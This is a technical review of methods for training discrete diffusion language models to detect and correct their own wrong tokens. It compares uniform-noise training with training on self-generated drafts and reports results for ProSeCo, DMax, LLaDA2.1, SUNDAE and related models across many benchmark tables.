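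Over 1,024 passes, SCDD made an average of 75 corrections per 100 tokens of text, compared with 40 for GIDD. Many of SCDD's corrections, however, may undo noise that its own sampler added. When SCDD fills a blank, it draws from the network's prediction mixed with uniform noise, in the proportion that the training schedule sets for that stage. With GIDD's mixture at $p_u=0.2$, about a third of the tokens SCDD writes halfway through generation are random. This noise keeps the text similar to the training examples, but it also gives the model easy errors to remove. Wang and colleagues show an unfinished text containing "haveulhu", which the next pass changes to "have received".

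The training noise also affects when the model makes corrections. When the noise schedule put most random tokens at high noise levels, SCDD made nearly 40% of its corrections in the first 200 of 512 passes. When the schedule concentrated them at low noise levels, SCDD made most of its corrections in the last 100 passes.

Another test shows how well SCDD detects the kind of error it was trained on. Wang and colleagues replaced between 5 and 50 tokens of real texts with random ones and ran a single pass. SCDD changed almost all the damaged tokens and restored the exact original in 64% to 69% of cases. With 50 errors, generative perplexity fell from 154.8 to 25.5. With only five, the pass removed most of the errors, but perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.8, probably because the pass also changed correct words.

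### The cost in likelihood

A model that expects random tokens can no longer assume that the visible text is correct. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes the task strictly harder than masked diffusion, because the model has to find the random tokens as well as replace them. If it knew which tokens were random, it could treat them as blanks, and the two tasks would be the same.

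The extra difficulty makes the model's predictions slightly worse. In the original GIDD experiments, validation perplexity rose from 23.05 with masking alone to 23.67 at $p_u=0.1$ and 24.38 at $p_u=0.2$. The increase was larger before the researchers changed the loss, which had put extreme weight on texts that were almost clean or almost destroyed. For the larger models, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 40.5% to 37.7% at $p_u=0.2$. These tests compare the probabilities of given answers, so the ability to revise doesn't help.

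Too much uniform noise can cancel the benefit. By generative perplexity, the 110-million-parameter GIDD model produced better text with $p_u=0.1$ than with 0.2. SCDD produced better text with 0.2, but its validation perplexity on LM1B rose from 39.16 to 46.54.

Training on uniform noise worsens likelihood compared with masking, but the gap shrinks with scale. The scaling study trained models with five mixtures of masking and uniform noise in 510 runs, then tested its predictions on larger models. The gap in likelihood between uniform and masked diffusion fell from 3.2% at $10^{18}$ training operations to 1.7% at $10^{21}$. The results also suggested that uniform models do best with more parameters and less data than masked models, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The largest model, with 10 billion parameters, matched the predicted trend for uniform noise, but it had no masked counterpart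 of the same size.

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found that worse validation perplexity need not mean worse results. They trained several kinds of model with 1.7 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. Duo, a purely uniform model, beat both the masked and the autoregressive model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, despite its higher validation perplexity. They also note that perplexities are not strictly comparable between masked and uniform models, because each kind of diffusion has its own bound on the likelihood. In their speed tests, Duo gave the best quality at many of the faster settings, although its text was slightly less varied. These results measure uniform diffusion as a whole and do not isolate its ability to correct errors.

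### Random errors at scale: LLaDA2.1

LLaDA2.1, which Ant Group and its university partners released in February 2026, applies error training to much larger models. Bie and colleagues describe a drafting stream, in which the model fills in blanks, and an editing stream, in which it recovers the original tokens from text with random errors. The model trains on both during continued pre-training (further training of an existing model on general text) and during fine-tuning on instructions.

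During generation, each stream has its own confidence threshold: $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ for filling a blank and $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ for overwriting a visible token. Users can trade accuracy for speed by changing these thresholds. The speed mode lowers $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, so the sampler accepts less certain tokens and relies on later edits to repair them. The quality mode keeps the thresholds high. Editing can also save time. Bie and colleagues observed that an uncorrected error lowers the model's confidence in later passes, so fewer tokens exceed the threshold.

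The next table compares average scores on 33 benchmarks with those of LLaDA2.0, which cannot edit. The second number in each cell is the average number of tokens per pass.

| Model | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, speed mode | LLaDA2.1, quality mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 100 billion parameters | 72.43 / 3.08 | 72.34 / 5.93 | 73.54 / 3.64 |
| Mini, 16 billion parameters | 63.39 / 2.60 | 62.07 / 5.34 | 63.90 / 3.12 |

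The speed mode nearly doubled the tokens per pass for Flash with almost no drop in its average score, but the effect on individual tasks varied widely. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Flash's score fell from 41.58 to 37.11 in speed mode and to 39.21 in quality mode. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its score rose from 82.30 to 84.20 in speed mode and to 88.90 in quality mode. Bie and colleagues recommend the quality mode for general conversation, where the faster settings can produce poor text. Very low thresholds can also make the model stutter, repeating short phrases.

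It is unclear from these scores how much the random errors contributed, because LLaDA2.1 also had further training and a new stage of reinforcement learning. A better test of editing compares the same model in speed mode with and without the ability to revise earlier blocks of text. On ten benchmarks, the extra editing raised Flash's average score from 70.69 to 72.67 and reduced its tokens per pass from 5.82 to 5.14.

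The training errors may not have been purely random either. Bie and colleagues mention a technique called "multi-turn forward", which exposes the model to a wider variety of editing situations, but they don't explain how it works. The name suggests the network runs several times on the same example. If its predictions from one run become part of the input to the next, LLaDA2.1 trained partly on its own errors.

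### Learning to tolerate an error

Training on random errors can also prepare a model for mistakes it cannot correct. Kumbong and colleagues' model first turns a text into several levels of numerical codes, from a few coarse ones to one detailed code per token. It then generates a new text level by level, predicting all the codes in a level at once. A wrong code at a coarse level affects every later level, because the model never returns to a finished level.

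To make the model more robust, Kumbong and colleagues replace some of the earlier codes in its training input with random codes from the same level, at a rate that depends on the level. The targets stay the same, so each finer code still describes the detail to add to the *correct* coarse version. The training therefore rewards the model for continuing as if there were no error. It does not teach the model to repair the wrong code or to compensate for it with the finer ones.

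### Compared with no errors at all

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* tests what random errors add to training by comparing two copies of a masked model for computer code, each with 500 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both copies for 2,000 steps with the same data and settings. One trained only on blanks, while the other also had some of its visible tokens replaced at random. The second copy's loss covered the blanks and the replaced tokens but not the correct visible tokens, so it did not directly reward the model for keeping correct code.

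The researchers then inserted errors into working programs by swapping an operator, a name or a value for another of the same type, such as "True" for "False". They kept only the programs that then failed their tests. Each model had four rounds to remask the tokens it was least confident about and predict them again. These are the shares of programs that passed their tests afterwards, averaged over four benchmarks, alongside the results for writing programs from scratch.

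| Model | Repairing programs | Writing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned on blanks only | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| Fine-tuned on blanks and random errors | 22.5% | 19.0% |

More training on blanks did not improve repair, so the improvement came from the random errors. The inserted errors were also more plausible than uniform noise, so practice on random tokens can carry over to subtler mistakes. The benefit for writing new programs is less clear. The model trained on random errors scored well above the one trained on blanks, but only 0.4 points above the original. Most of its advantage over the model trained on blanks came from avoiding the harm caused by that extra training.

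The general ability of a model can matter more than practice with errors. Dream, a masked model with seven billion parameters and no such practice, repaired 73% to 78% of programs with one wrong token. However, the token it was least certain about was the wrong one in only 9% of cases. When researchers damaged one token in correct programs that Dream itself had written, its success rate at repairing them fell from 53% after one round of revision to 43% after four.

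The researchers also trained small models on Sudoku from scratch, which rules out any effect of earlier training. The model trained on random digits solved more damaged boards than the one trained only on blanks, and it was at least as good at filling in empty squares.

Training on uniform noise, compared with training on no errors, makes a model better at finding and repairing wrong tokens and improves text written in few passes. The evidence for repair is stronger because it comes from programs that either run or fail, while the evidence for better text rests mainly on generative perplexity. In the repair tests, however, the researchers chose the errors. GIDD's correction step did improve texts that its models had written, but those models were small and made many crude mistakes, and random tokens resemble such mistakes more than they resemble a wrong digit in an otherwise sound calculation.

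## Training an editor on its own drafts: methods and direct comparisons with uniform noise

A model that starts from random tokens receives pure uniform noise only in its first pass. After that, its input is its own predictions, unless the sampler keeps adding fresh noise. *Step-unrolled Denoising Autoencoders for Text Generation* (Savinov, Chung and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains its model, SUNDAE, first on random tokens and then on the text the model has just produced from them. Newer methods for masked diffusion models do the same, but start from masked tokens.

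### From random tokens to the model's own text

SUNDAE's training procedure takes a real text $x$ and replaces a random share of its tokens, anywhere from none to all, with tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary. The network reads this damaged text $x_0$ and predicts the original. The procedure then samples a complete new text $x_1$ from those predictions, and the network predicts the original again, this time from $x_1$. If $f_\theta(x\mid x_0)$ is the probability that the network gives to the original after reading $x_0$, the loss is

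$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(x\mid x_0)+\log f_\theta(x\mid x_1)\right].$$

The first term trains the network on uniform noise as usual, and the second trains it on self-generated corruption. No gradient flows back through the sampling of $x_1$, so the second term trains the network to correct a draft but not to write drafts that are easier to correct. Unlike the walkback method of Bengio and colleagues, SUNDAE feeds each reconstruction back into the network without corrupting it again.

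Savinov and colleagues tested the second term on English-to-German translation with a 63-million-parameter model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human reference. With the first term alone, the model scored 11.19. Adding the second raised the score to 26.57, close to the 27.3 of a standard left-to-right model. Adding a third term, for a draft of the draft, gave 26.25 and slowed training.

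SUNDAE provides an early comparison between uniform noise alone and uniform noise plus the model's own errors. The difference is very large, but part of it comes from the sampler. SUNDAE feeds each output into the next pass without adding noise, so a model trained only on random tokens receives unfamiliar inputs almost immediately. The loss term for the model's own errors also doubles the number of training passes per step.

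In one published example, the model translated a German sentence about coming out of an experience stronger. After the first pass, the English ended in "I I stronger", because the sampler had chosen neighbouring words independently. The second pass changed this to "I me stronger" and the third to "I emerged stronger". In each later pass, the model could use all the words from the previous pass to coordinate its choices.

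### The recipe for masked models

A masked diffusion model begins with blanks, so its errors come from filling them. The usual way to produce such errors for training has four steps:

1. The procedure takes a clean text and turns some of its tokens into [MASK].
2. The network predicts the missing tokens, and the procedure writes these predictions into some or all of the blanks. It treats the result as fixed data, with no gradient flowing back through it.
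3. The network reads this draft and predicts the original token at each position.
4. The loss penalises low probabilities for the original tokens. Most methods add the ordinary loss for filling blanks, so that the model keeps that skill.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the procedure masks 50, and the network predicts 35 of those correctly. The draft then contains 15 wrong tokens and 85 correct ones. If the loss covers every position, it trains the network to correct the 15 and leave the 85 unchanged. Masking more of the text produces more errors, often next to each other. As the network improves, the same masking rate produces fewer errors.

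Drafts also give the network practice at reading misleading text. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about France. If "banana" replaces "France", the model becomes less certain and gives "Eiffel" a probability of 0.33, without favouring any particular wrong answer. If "Japan" replaces "France", the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. A plausible error can therefore lead the model to make further confident errors nearby, while a random one mostly removes information.

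*BiMoGen* (2026) applies this method beyond prose, to a model that generates human movement from text and text from movement. During training, the model fills the output with its own most likely predictions and learns to recover the correct token at every position.

### Several rounds of drafting

A single round of drafting does not train the network on errors that build up over many passes. Deeper Self-Prediction, introduced in *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion* (Asada and Miwa, 2026), addresses this by repeating the drafting $K$ times. The network fills the blanks with its most likely tokens, the procedure masks the resulting text at the same rate as before, and the network fills it again. The target in every round is the original text, and the total loss is the sum over all rounds.

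From the second round on, the network's input contains both blanks and visible tokens that may be wrong, as a masked model's input does during generation. The amount of computation grows with the number of rounds.

Asada and Miwa also changed how the sampler chooses tokens to remask. Their method, UCB-guided decoding, favours tokens whose predictions are uncertain, but adds a bonus for positions it has seldom remasked, so it sometimes remasks a high-confidence token that may still be wrong. They tested both changes on a one-billion-parameter model that writes news summaries (the XSum dataset) and questions about a passage (SQuAD). They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human reference, and used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to assess whether each output was faithful to or consistent with its source.

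| Training | Decoder | Summaries: ROUGE-L | Summaries: faithfulness | Questions: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | Standard | 30.92 | 27.20 | 63.60 |
| Deeper Self-Prediction | Standard | 33.79 | 25.69 | 54.86 |
| Masking only | UCB-guided | 33.93 | 43.60 | 74.98 |
| Deeper Self-Prediction | UCB-guided | 35.26 | 47.51 | 76.92 |

With the standard decoder, the new training increased the overlap with human summaries but lowered the judge's scores for faithfulness or consistency. The judge's scores also fell on two further datasets. With the new decoder, the training raised the judge's scores on all four datasets, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Most of the total gain therefore came from the decoder. The baseline trained on blanks alone, so the experiment does not compare the model's own errors with random ones.

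### ProSeCo: one network for drafting and correcting

ProSeCo trains an editor on its own drafts using two passes through the network per step instead of three. It first runs the network on a masked text and calculates the usual loss, as in ordinary training. It then gets a draft without an extra pass by taking the network's most likely token at every position, and runs the network again to correct that draft.

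Let $t$ be the masking rate and $m_i$ be 1 at a blank and 0 elsewhere. If $q_i$ is the probability of the true token given the masked text, and $r_i$ is its probability given the draft, the loss under LLaDA's masking rule is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(m_i\log q_i+\log r_i\right)\right].$$

The first term covers only the masked positions, while the second covers every token in the draft, including those already correct. Drafts made from heavily masked texts contain more errors and are harder to repair, and the factor $1/t$ reduces their weight. Schiff and colleagues found that this weighting worked better than a constant one when they trained small models to design molecules.

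During generation, the sampler alternates between filling blanks and correcting:

1. The network predicts the blanks, as in an ordinary masked model.
2. At regular intervals, the sampler provisionally fills every remaining blank with the most likely token, so that the network can read a complete draft.
3. The network runs on this draft up to a set number of times, and the sampler replaces the tokens with the new predictions after each run.
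4. The sampler copies the corrected tokens into the positions it had already committed. The other positions become blanks again.
5. The predictions from the last correction determine which blanks it fills next.

The model generates tokens in blocks of 32, but it can also correct earlier blocks. Each correction takes a full run of the network, so users can trade speed for accuracy by changing how often and for how long the model makes corrections.

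### The matched test on LLaDA

Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter base version of LLaDA on about 400 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and code. They compared training with blanks only, with blanks and uniform noise in the style of GIDD, and with ProSeCo's drafts. All three runs used the same starting model, data and fine-tuning settings. A fourth run trained on blanks only for twice as many steps, because ProSeCo uses two passes per step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP) and two mathematics tests (GSM8K and the harder MATH).

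| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 58.54 | 56.88 | 88.86 | 46.60 |
| Blanks only, twice the steps | 62.80 | 56.35 | 89.61 | 48.08 |
| Blanks and uniform noise | 64.02 | 56.88 | 89.01 | 48.52 |
| Own drafts, without correction | 69.51 | 57.41 | 91.36 | 51.98 |
| Own drafts, with correction | 72.56 | 69.31 | 92.19 | 55.06 |

The model trained on its own drafts scored higher than the model trained on uniform noise on all four tests, even when it made no corrections during generation and the uniform-noise model used a correction algorithm.

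Some of these margins are more reliable than others. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 5.5-point lead amounts to nine problems, and its standard error is about five points if the problems are treated as independent. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, the lead is 3.5 points with a standard error of about one. The GSM8K lead of 2.4 points is about twice its standard error, and the MBPP lead of half a point is negligible. These estimates ignore the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

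Doubling the steps of ordinary training improved three of the four scores, but all four stayed below those of ProSeCo, the draft-trained model, so more ordinary training does not explain ProSeCo's gain. However, doubling the steps helped about as much as adding uniform noise, and no run combined uniform noise with twice the steps. Some of ProSeCo's lead over uniform noise could therefore come from the extra computation of its second pass.

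### Gains without any corrections

An ordinary sampler never changes a committed token, so the draft-trained model's better scores without correction must come from how it fills blanks. Schiff and colleagues suggest that practice on drafts makes the model less easily misled by mistakes in its input. They also suggest that the second loss may act as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. The first explanation depends on the errors being realistic, while the second might also apply to other kinds of error.

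PURL, a method by Zheng and colleagues, provides further evidence of this effect. It takes a partly masked text and replaces a few visible tokens with wrong tokens sampled from the model. The network learns to fill the blanks, correct the wrong tokens and keep the right ones, while two small added components learn which blanks to fill and which visible tokens to edit. The experiments used 125-million-parameter models that solve GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs.

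When PURL filled one blank per pass, it solved 54.97% of the problems without making any edits. A version trained without wrong tokens solved 46.02%. This suggests that training on errors can help even a model that never revises. But when Zheng and colleagues built the method up one component at a time, adding the wrong tokens before the components that choose positions, accuracy rose only from 40.33% to 41.55%. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the method.

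With eight blanks per pass, PURL averaged 1.27 edits per answer and solved 44.05% of the problems. The version without the wrong tokens solved 33.36% and made no edits, although it had the component for choosing what to edit. Further tests switched editing on and off in a single trained model. Editing raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.6 points with the same number of passes, so the edits themselves helped when the model wrote quickly.

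### What correction costs

ProSeCo's correction steps added 11.9 points on MBPP but less than one on GSM8K. The best scores also took far more computation than ordinary generation. The next table gives accuracy followed by the average number of passes per answer.

| Model and setting | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 58.54 / 248 | 56.88 / 290 | 88.86 / 214 | 46.60 / 259 |
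| ProSeCo, fast | 60.98 / 61 | 62.70 / 111 | 90.90 / 120 | 49.56 / 81 |
| ProSeCo, balanced | 70.12 / 214 | 66.93 / 219 | 91.28 / 229 | 54.36 / 321 |
| ProSeCo, maximum | 72.56 / 499 | 69.31 / 818 | 92.19 / 343 | 55.06 / 748 |

The balanced setting kept most of the improvement with roughly the same compute as ordinary generation. It fills four blanks per pass and uses the passes it saves for corrections. The fast setting used between a quarter and just over half as many passes as the model trained on blanks only and still scored higher. Schiff and colleagues chose these settings after trying many combinations on the same four benchmarks, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new problems.

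Without the training, the correction steps do harm. When the researchers applied the balanced setting to the model trained only on blanks, its HumanEval score fell from 58.54% to 1.83% and its GSM8K score from 88.86% to 60.42%. That model had never learned to make predictions at visible positions, so the correction steps ruined its programs. Remasking was safer. With ReMDM, the same model reached 62.20% on HumanEval after extra tuning of the sampler, but it scored slightly lower than it originally had on the other three tests.

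Schiff and colleagues did not test their correction sampler on the model trained with uniform noise. The table therefore shows how much correction improves the draft-trained model, but not whether that model edits better than the uniform-noise model would with the same sampler.

### Writing text from scratch

ProSeCo also did well on free text, although the comparison with uniform noise is much looser. Schiff and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter model on web pages and had it write 5,000 texts. They measured generative perplexity, entropy and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a real one. Each cell below gives the results for budgets of 128 and 1,024 passes, in that order.

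| Model | MAUVE (higher is better) | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 0.015 / 0.042 | 61.5 / 51.3 | 5.52 / 5.46 |
| Blanks only, with ReMDM | 0.057 / 0.403 | 42.5 / 28.6 | 5.43 / 5.38 |
| PRISM, which trains an error detector | 0.118 / 0.527 | 21.5 / 15.3 | 5.18 / 5.10 |
| GIDD, blanks and uniform noise | 0.268 / 0.356 | 95.1 / 76.1 | 5.00 / 4.94 |
| ProSeCo | 0.295 / 0.604 | 23.1 / 10.9 | 5.45 / 5.22 |

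With 128 passes, ProSeCo's MAUVE score was only slightly above GIDD's, but it rose much more with extra passes. A left-to-right model scored 0.76. With 1,024 passes, ProSeCo's perplexity was lower than real text's 14.8, meaning its writing was more predictable than human writing. Its entropy had also fallen below real text's 5.44.

The difference between GIDD and ProSeCo cannot be attributed to their training errors. GIDD was a released model with its own training history, and it wrote texts of 512 tokens while the others wrote 1,024. Shorter texts tend to have lower entropy because they have less room for different words. ProSeCo used a loss that weighted wrong tokens more than right ones. Its sampler changed at most 100 tokens per correction step, which the researchers chose because it made the texts more varied and raised MAUVE. The fine-tuning of LLaDA is much better evidence about the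 source of the errors.

### DMax: drafts for faster decoding

In *DMax*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own errors to make it faster. They start from LLaDA2.0-mini, which cannot edit, and train it to write many tokens per pass and repair the resulting mistakes. They call the method "on-policy uniform training", although the wrong tokens in training come from the current version of the model rather than from uniform noise. As in uniform diffusion, the model can change any token in the block it is writing.

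The procedure masks 75% of a text and fills all the blanks by sampling from the model's predictions. Sampling can produce different errors each time the procedure uses the same text, whereas ProSeCo always takes the most likely token. The model then trains on the masked text and the filled-in draft, with a loss at every position in both. The model, LLaDA2.0-mini, also generated the target texts (0.7 million mathematics answers and 1.0 million code answers), and training on its own answers brings other risks.

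DMax's second component is soft parallel decoding. When an ordinary model reads a token, it receives that token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. DMax instead gives the network a mixture of the token's embedding and the embedding of [MASK]. If the model predicted the token with probability $p$, the mixture is

$$h=p\,e_{\text{token}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{mask}},$$

which the decoder then rescales to a suitable length. A token with a probability of 0.6 is therefore 60% word and 40% blank. This tells the network in the next pass how far to trust each of its earlier choices. The decoder repeats its passes over a block of 32 tokens until the predictions stop changing or all of them are very confident, and then moves on.

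Chen and colleagues compared DMax with the original model and with a version trained on uniform noise. They report that they trained this version with the same settings as DMax, apart from the errors. The table gives accuracy, and its last column gives the average number of tokens per pass for the original model and DMax.

| Benchmark | Original | Uniform noise | DMax | Tokens per pass, original / DMax |
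|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 68.7% | 92.1% | 2.04 / 5.48 |
| MATH500 | 75.8% | 33.6% | 75.4% | 2.58 / 5.94 |
| Minerva-Algebra | 91.4% | 42.7% | 91.5% | 3.01 / 7.03 |
| ASDIV | 92.8% | 80.8% | 92.5% | 2.03 / 5.62 |
| HumanEval | 84.2% | 15.2% | 83.5% | 4.38 / 7.36 |
| MBPP | 80.6% | 23.4% | 79.2% | 2.71 / 5.86 |

DMax more than doubled the number of tokens per pass on most benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. The model trained on uniform noise became much worse than the original and no faster overall. Chen and colleagues observed that this model failed to fix wrong tokens and kept changing correct ones, so its blocks switched back and forth between versions.

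This is the largest gap between the two kinds of training in any experiment, but the models also decoded differently. DMax used soft parallel decoding, while the uniform-noise model replaced every token in the block in each pass until no token changed. A separate GSM8K experiment shows how much the decoder matters. At a confidence threshold of 0, the model fills the whole block in the first pass.

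| Training | Decoding | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard, no revision | 92.6% | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Original | Soft | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Own drafts | Ordinary tokens, with revision | 92.6% | 90.1% | 68.2% |
| Own drafts | Soft | 93.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, training on drafts and allowing revision raised accuracy by 12 points, and soft decoding added two more. At a threshold of 0, soft decoding added 22 points. The original model could not use soft decoding because it had never learned to produce the same answer from either a blank or its own prediction.

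No result in this table is exactly comparable to the uniform-noise model's score of 68.7%. That model's decoder replaced every token in each pass, which most resembles decoding with ordinary tokens at a threshold of 0, where the draft-trained model scored almost the same, 68.2%. If that is the right comparison, the different decoders could explain the whole gap in accuracy on GSM8K, although the uniform-noise model would still be much slower. If a threshold of 0.5 is the fairer match, the draft-trained model leads by 21 points. Running both models with the same decoder would show how much of the gap comes from training.

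The amount of damage may have differed too. If the uniform-noise model kept the 75% corruption rate, three quarters of the tokens in its damaged texts were random. A draft made at the same rate contains many correct guesses, so it has fewer errors and preserves more of the meaning. Uniform noise caused no such collapse in LLaDA2.1 or in the fine-tuning of LLaDA, where it raised or maintained every score. The collapse therefore seems to come from this set-up rather than from random errors in general.

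### Retraining LLaDA2.1's editor

Yao's method, Self-Generated T2T (token-to-token editing), briefly trains LLaDA2.1's existing editor on the model's own errors. It leaves the generation procedure unchanged.

The procedure masks between 30% and 80% of a text and fills some of the blanks with the model's most likely tokens. In 5% of the filled positions it writes a random token instead. The result contains blanks, wrong tokens and right tokens, and the loss gives each group its own weight:

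$$\mathcal{L}=1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{blank}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}.$$

Yao trained only a small set of added weights, using 50,000 English educational web pages. These texts were unrelated to the tests, which covered factual questions (TriviaQA), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), Chinese primary-school mathematics (CMATH) and a mathematics competition (AIME 2025). Each cell gives the results before and after the extra training.

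| Benchmark | Accuracy | Edits per answer | Tokens per answer | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43.71% → 44.59% | 5.11 → 2.39 | 113 → 93 | 66 → 64 |
| PIQA | 82.37% → 84.00% | 3.04 → 1.64 | 113 → 92 | 62 → 57 |
| CMATH | 82.33% → 87.80% | 11.92 → 7.54 | 280 → 435 | 101 → 255 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.00% → 30.00% | 130.20 → 86.00 | 5,585 → 5,898 | 1,548 → 1,566 |

The model made fewer edits on every benchmark, and its accuracy rose on three of them. On AIME, it solved nine of the 30 problems both before and after, but 30 problems are too few to reliably detect a modest change.

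Most of the gain on CMATH came from answers in which the original model had calculated correctly and then written the wrong final number. In one problem, a factory saves 39 tons of coal a day for 30 days. The original model correctly calculated the total as 1,170 but gave 11,770 as its final answer. The retrained model gave 1,170 after a single edit. In the bus problem that produced "4440" instead of "1440", the retrained model reached the right answer with 11 edits instead of 17. After retraining, 52 of the CMATH answers still had this kind of error.

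Some gains came from stopping sooner. One TriviaQA question asks which dog breed, besides the Newfoundland, shares its name with an area on Canada's eastern coast. The original model started discussing ice hockey teams and contradicted itself, using 7,819 tokens and 59 edits without naming a breed. The retrained model answered "labrador" in 49 tokens with no edits.

Fewer edits do not prove that the editor improved, because the model may have made fewer mistakes in its first drafts or become less willing to change them. On CMATH, some of the extra accuracy may come from writing fewer tokens per pass and longer answers, rather than from better editing. The retrained model took two and a half times as many passes and averaged about 1.7 tokens per pass, down from 2.8. Writing fewer tokens at once reduces the errors that parallel decoding causes.

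The experiment's main weakness is the lack of a random-token baseline, which Yao names as a next step. That baseline would be a second copy of LLaDA2.1 trained on the same 50,000 pages with random errors. The results show that a small amount of training on drafts can change how an existing editor behaves, but not that random errors would have worked less well.

### How the methods differ

The methods share a basic idea but differ in the draft, the loss and the use of random tokens. The last column gives the computation each method adds to ordinary training, which uses one pass per step.

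| Method | How it picks draft tokens | What it fills or replaces | Where the loss applies | Random tokens | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNDAE | Sampling | The whole text | Every position, both passes | All errors in the first pass | One training pass |
| Deeper Self-Prediction | Most likely token | All blanks, then masks the text again | The whole target text, every round | None | One training pass per extra round |
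| ProSeCo | Most likely token | All blanks | Blanks first, then the whole draft | None | One training pass |
| DMax | Sampling | All blanks, 75% of the text | Every position, both passes | None | One drafting pass and one training pass |
| Self-Generated T2T | Most likely token | Some of the blanks | Every position, with three weights | 5% of filled positions | One drafting pass |
| PURL | Sampling, wrong tokens only | A few visible tokens | Every position, with three weights | None | One drafting pass |

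A drafting pass takes less compute than a training pass because it computes no gradients. None of these experiments varies only whether the draft uses sampled tokens or the most likely ones, so it is unclear which is better. They also don't isolate the effect of the 5% of random tokens in Self-Generated T2T.

Schiff and colleagues' fine-tuning of LLaDA best isolates the effect of the source of the errors. It compares random and self-generated errors in copies of the same model, with the same data and fine-tuning settings, and includes a check on the amount of ordinary training. The two sides of DMax's comparison use different decoders, Self-Generated T2T has no uniform-noise version, and SUNDAE adds the model's own errors to random ones instead of replacing them. The best evidence therefore favors self-generated errors over uniform noise for mathematics, by about two to three and a half points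 before any correction. The advantage on code is less certain.

Even this comparison changes more than the source of the errors. ProSeCo's drafts contain no blanks, whereas the uniform-noise model was trained on blanks and random tokens together. The two models were probably also trained on different numbers of wrong tokens, and ProSeCo used more computation per step. A cleaner test would damage the same positions in the same texts and vary only the source of the replacement tokens. PURL's procedure would suit this because it chooses the positions first and then makes sure that every replacement is wrong. Drawing those replacements from the whole vocabulary instead of from the model would give a uniform-noise version with errors in exactly the same places.

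## Keeping wrong tokens and overwriting right ones

An editor can fail by keeping a wrong token or by changing a right one. Benchmark scores combine the two failures, as do edit counts such as those Yao reported for Self-Generated T2T. To measure the failures separately, an experimenter needs texts whose wrong tokens are known.

One mistake can involve both failures. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) trains a model that can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. In one test, the stray fragment "Ric" came before the correct word "fiber". The model kept the fragment and overwrote "fiber" to complete the word "Richet".

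### When the rule keeps a token the network doubts

LLaDA2.1's editor replaces a token only when an alternative's probability passes a threshold, usually 0.5, so a wrong token can survive even when the network gives it a very low probability. *Targeted Remasking* tried this rule on the sentence "He felt very purple". The network gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the word stayed because the best alternatives, "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11, were below the threshold.

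The same rule can overwrite a correct token too early. On a question with the answer 857, LLaDA2.1 replaced the correct "8" with a "6" that had a probability of 0.64, while the surrounding text was incomplete. When the sampler remasked the "8" and waited for more context, the network restored it with a probability of 0.94.

*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) therefore changed the rule without retraining the model. The new sampler remasks any token whose own probability falls below 0.7, whether or not a good replacement exists. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that LLaDA2.1-mini solved with each way of choosing suspect tokens and each way of revising them. It solved 86.6% without revision.

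| How the sampler chooses suspect tokens | Overwriting | Remasking |
|---|---|---|
| Another token passes the threshold | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| The token's own probability is low | 89.4% | 91.1% |

Neither change helped much alone, but together they added 1.6 points and required about twice as many passes. The method did not help Dream or the original LLaDA, which had not been trained to correct errors. A sampler can use the network's low confidence to find errors only if the network assigns low confidence to the tokens that are wrong.

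Researchers measure this in two ways. The confidence gap is the average probability the network gives to correct visible tokens, minus the average for wrong ones. The hit rate is how often a wrong token is among those with the lowest probabilities. These measures can disagree. In tests on programs with one wrong token, *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* found a larger gap for Dream (0.58) than for LLaDA (0.24), but Dream gave the wrong token the lowest probability only half as often as LLaDA did. A program contains many correct tokens, and if even one of them has a lower probability than the wrong token, the wrong token no longer ranks lowest.

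### Preservation bias

In other cases the network itself predicts the wrong token. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, call this preservation bias, a model's tendency to repeat its own wrong committed tokens. They let LLaDA-8B-Instruct commit its most confident predictions, picked out the wrong ones, and checked what the network predicted at those positions once the wrong tokens were visible. The table shows the results before and after training with their method, SCOPE.

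| Model | Keeps the wrong token | Restores the right token | Switches to some other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 70.1% | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| After SCOPE | 17.0% | 50.2% | 32.8% |

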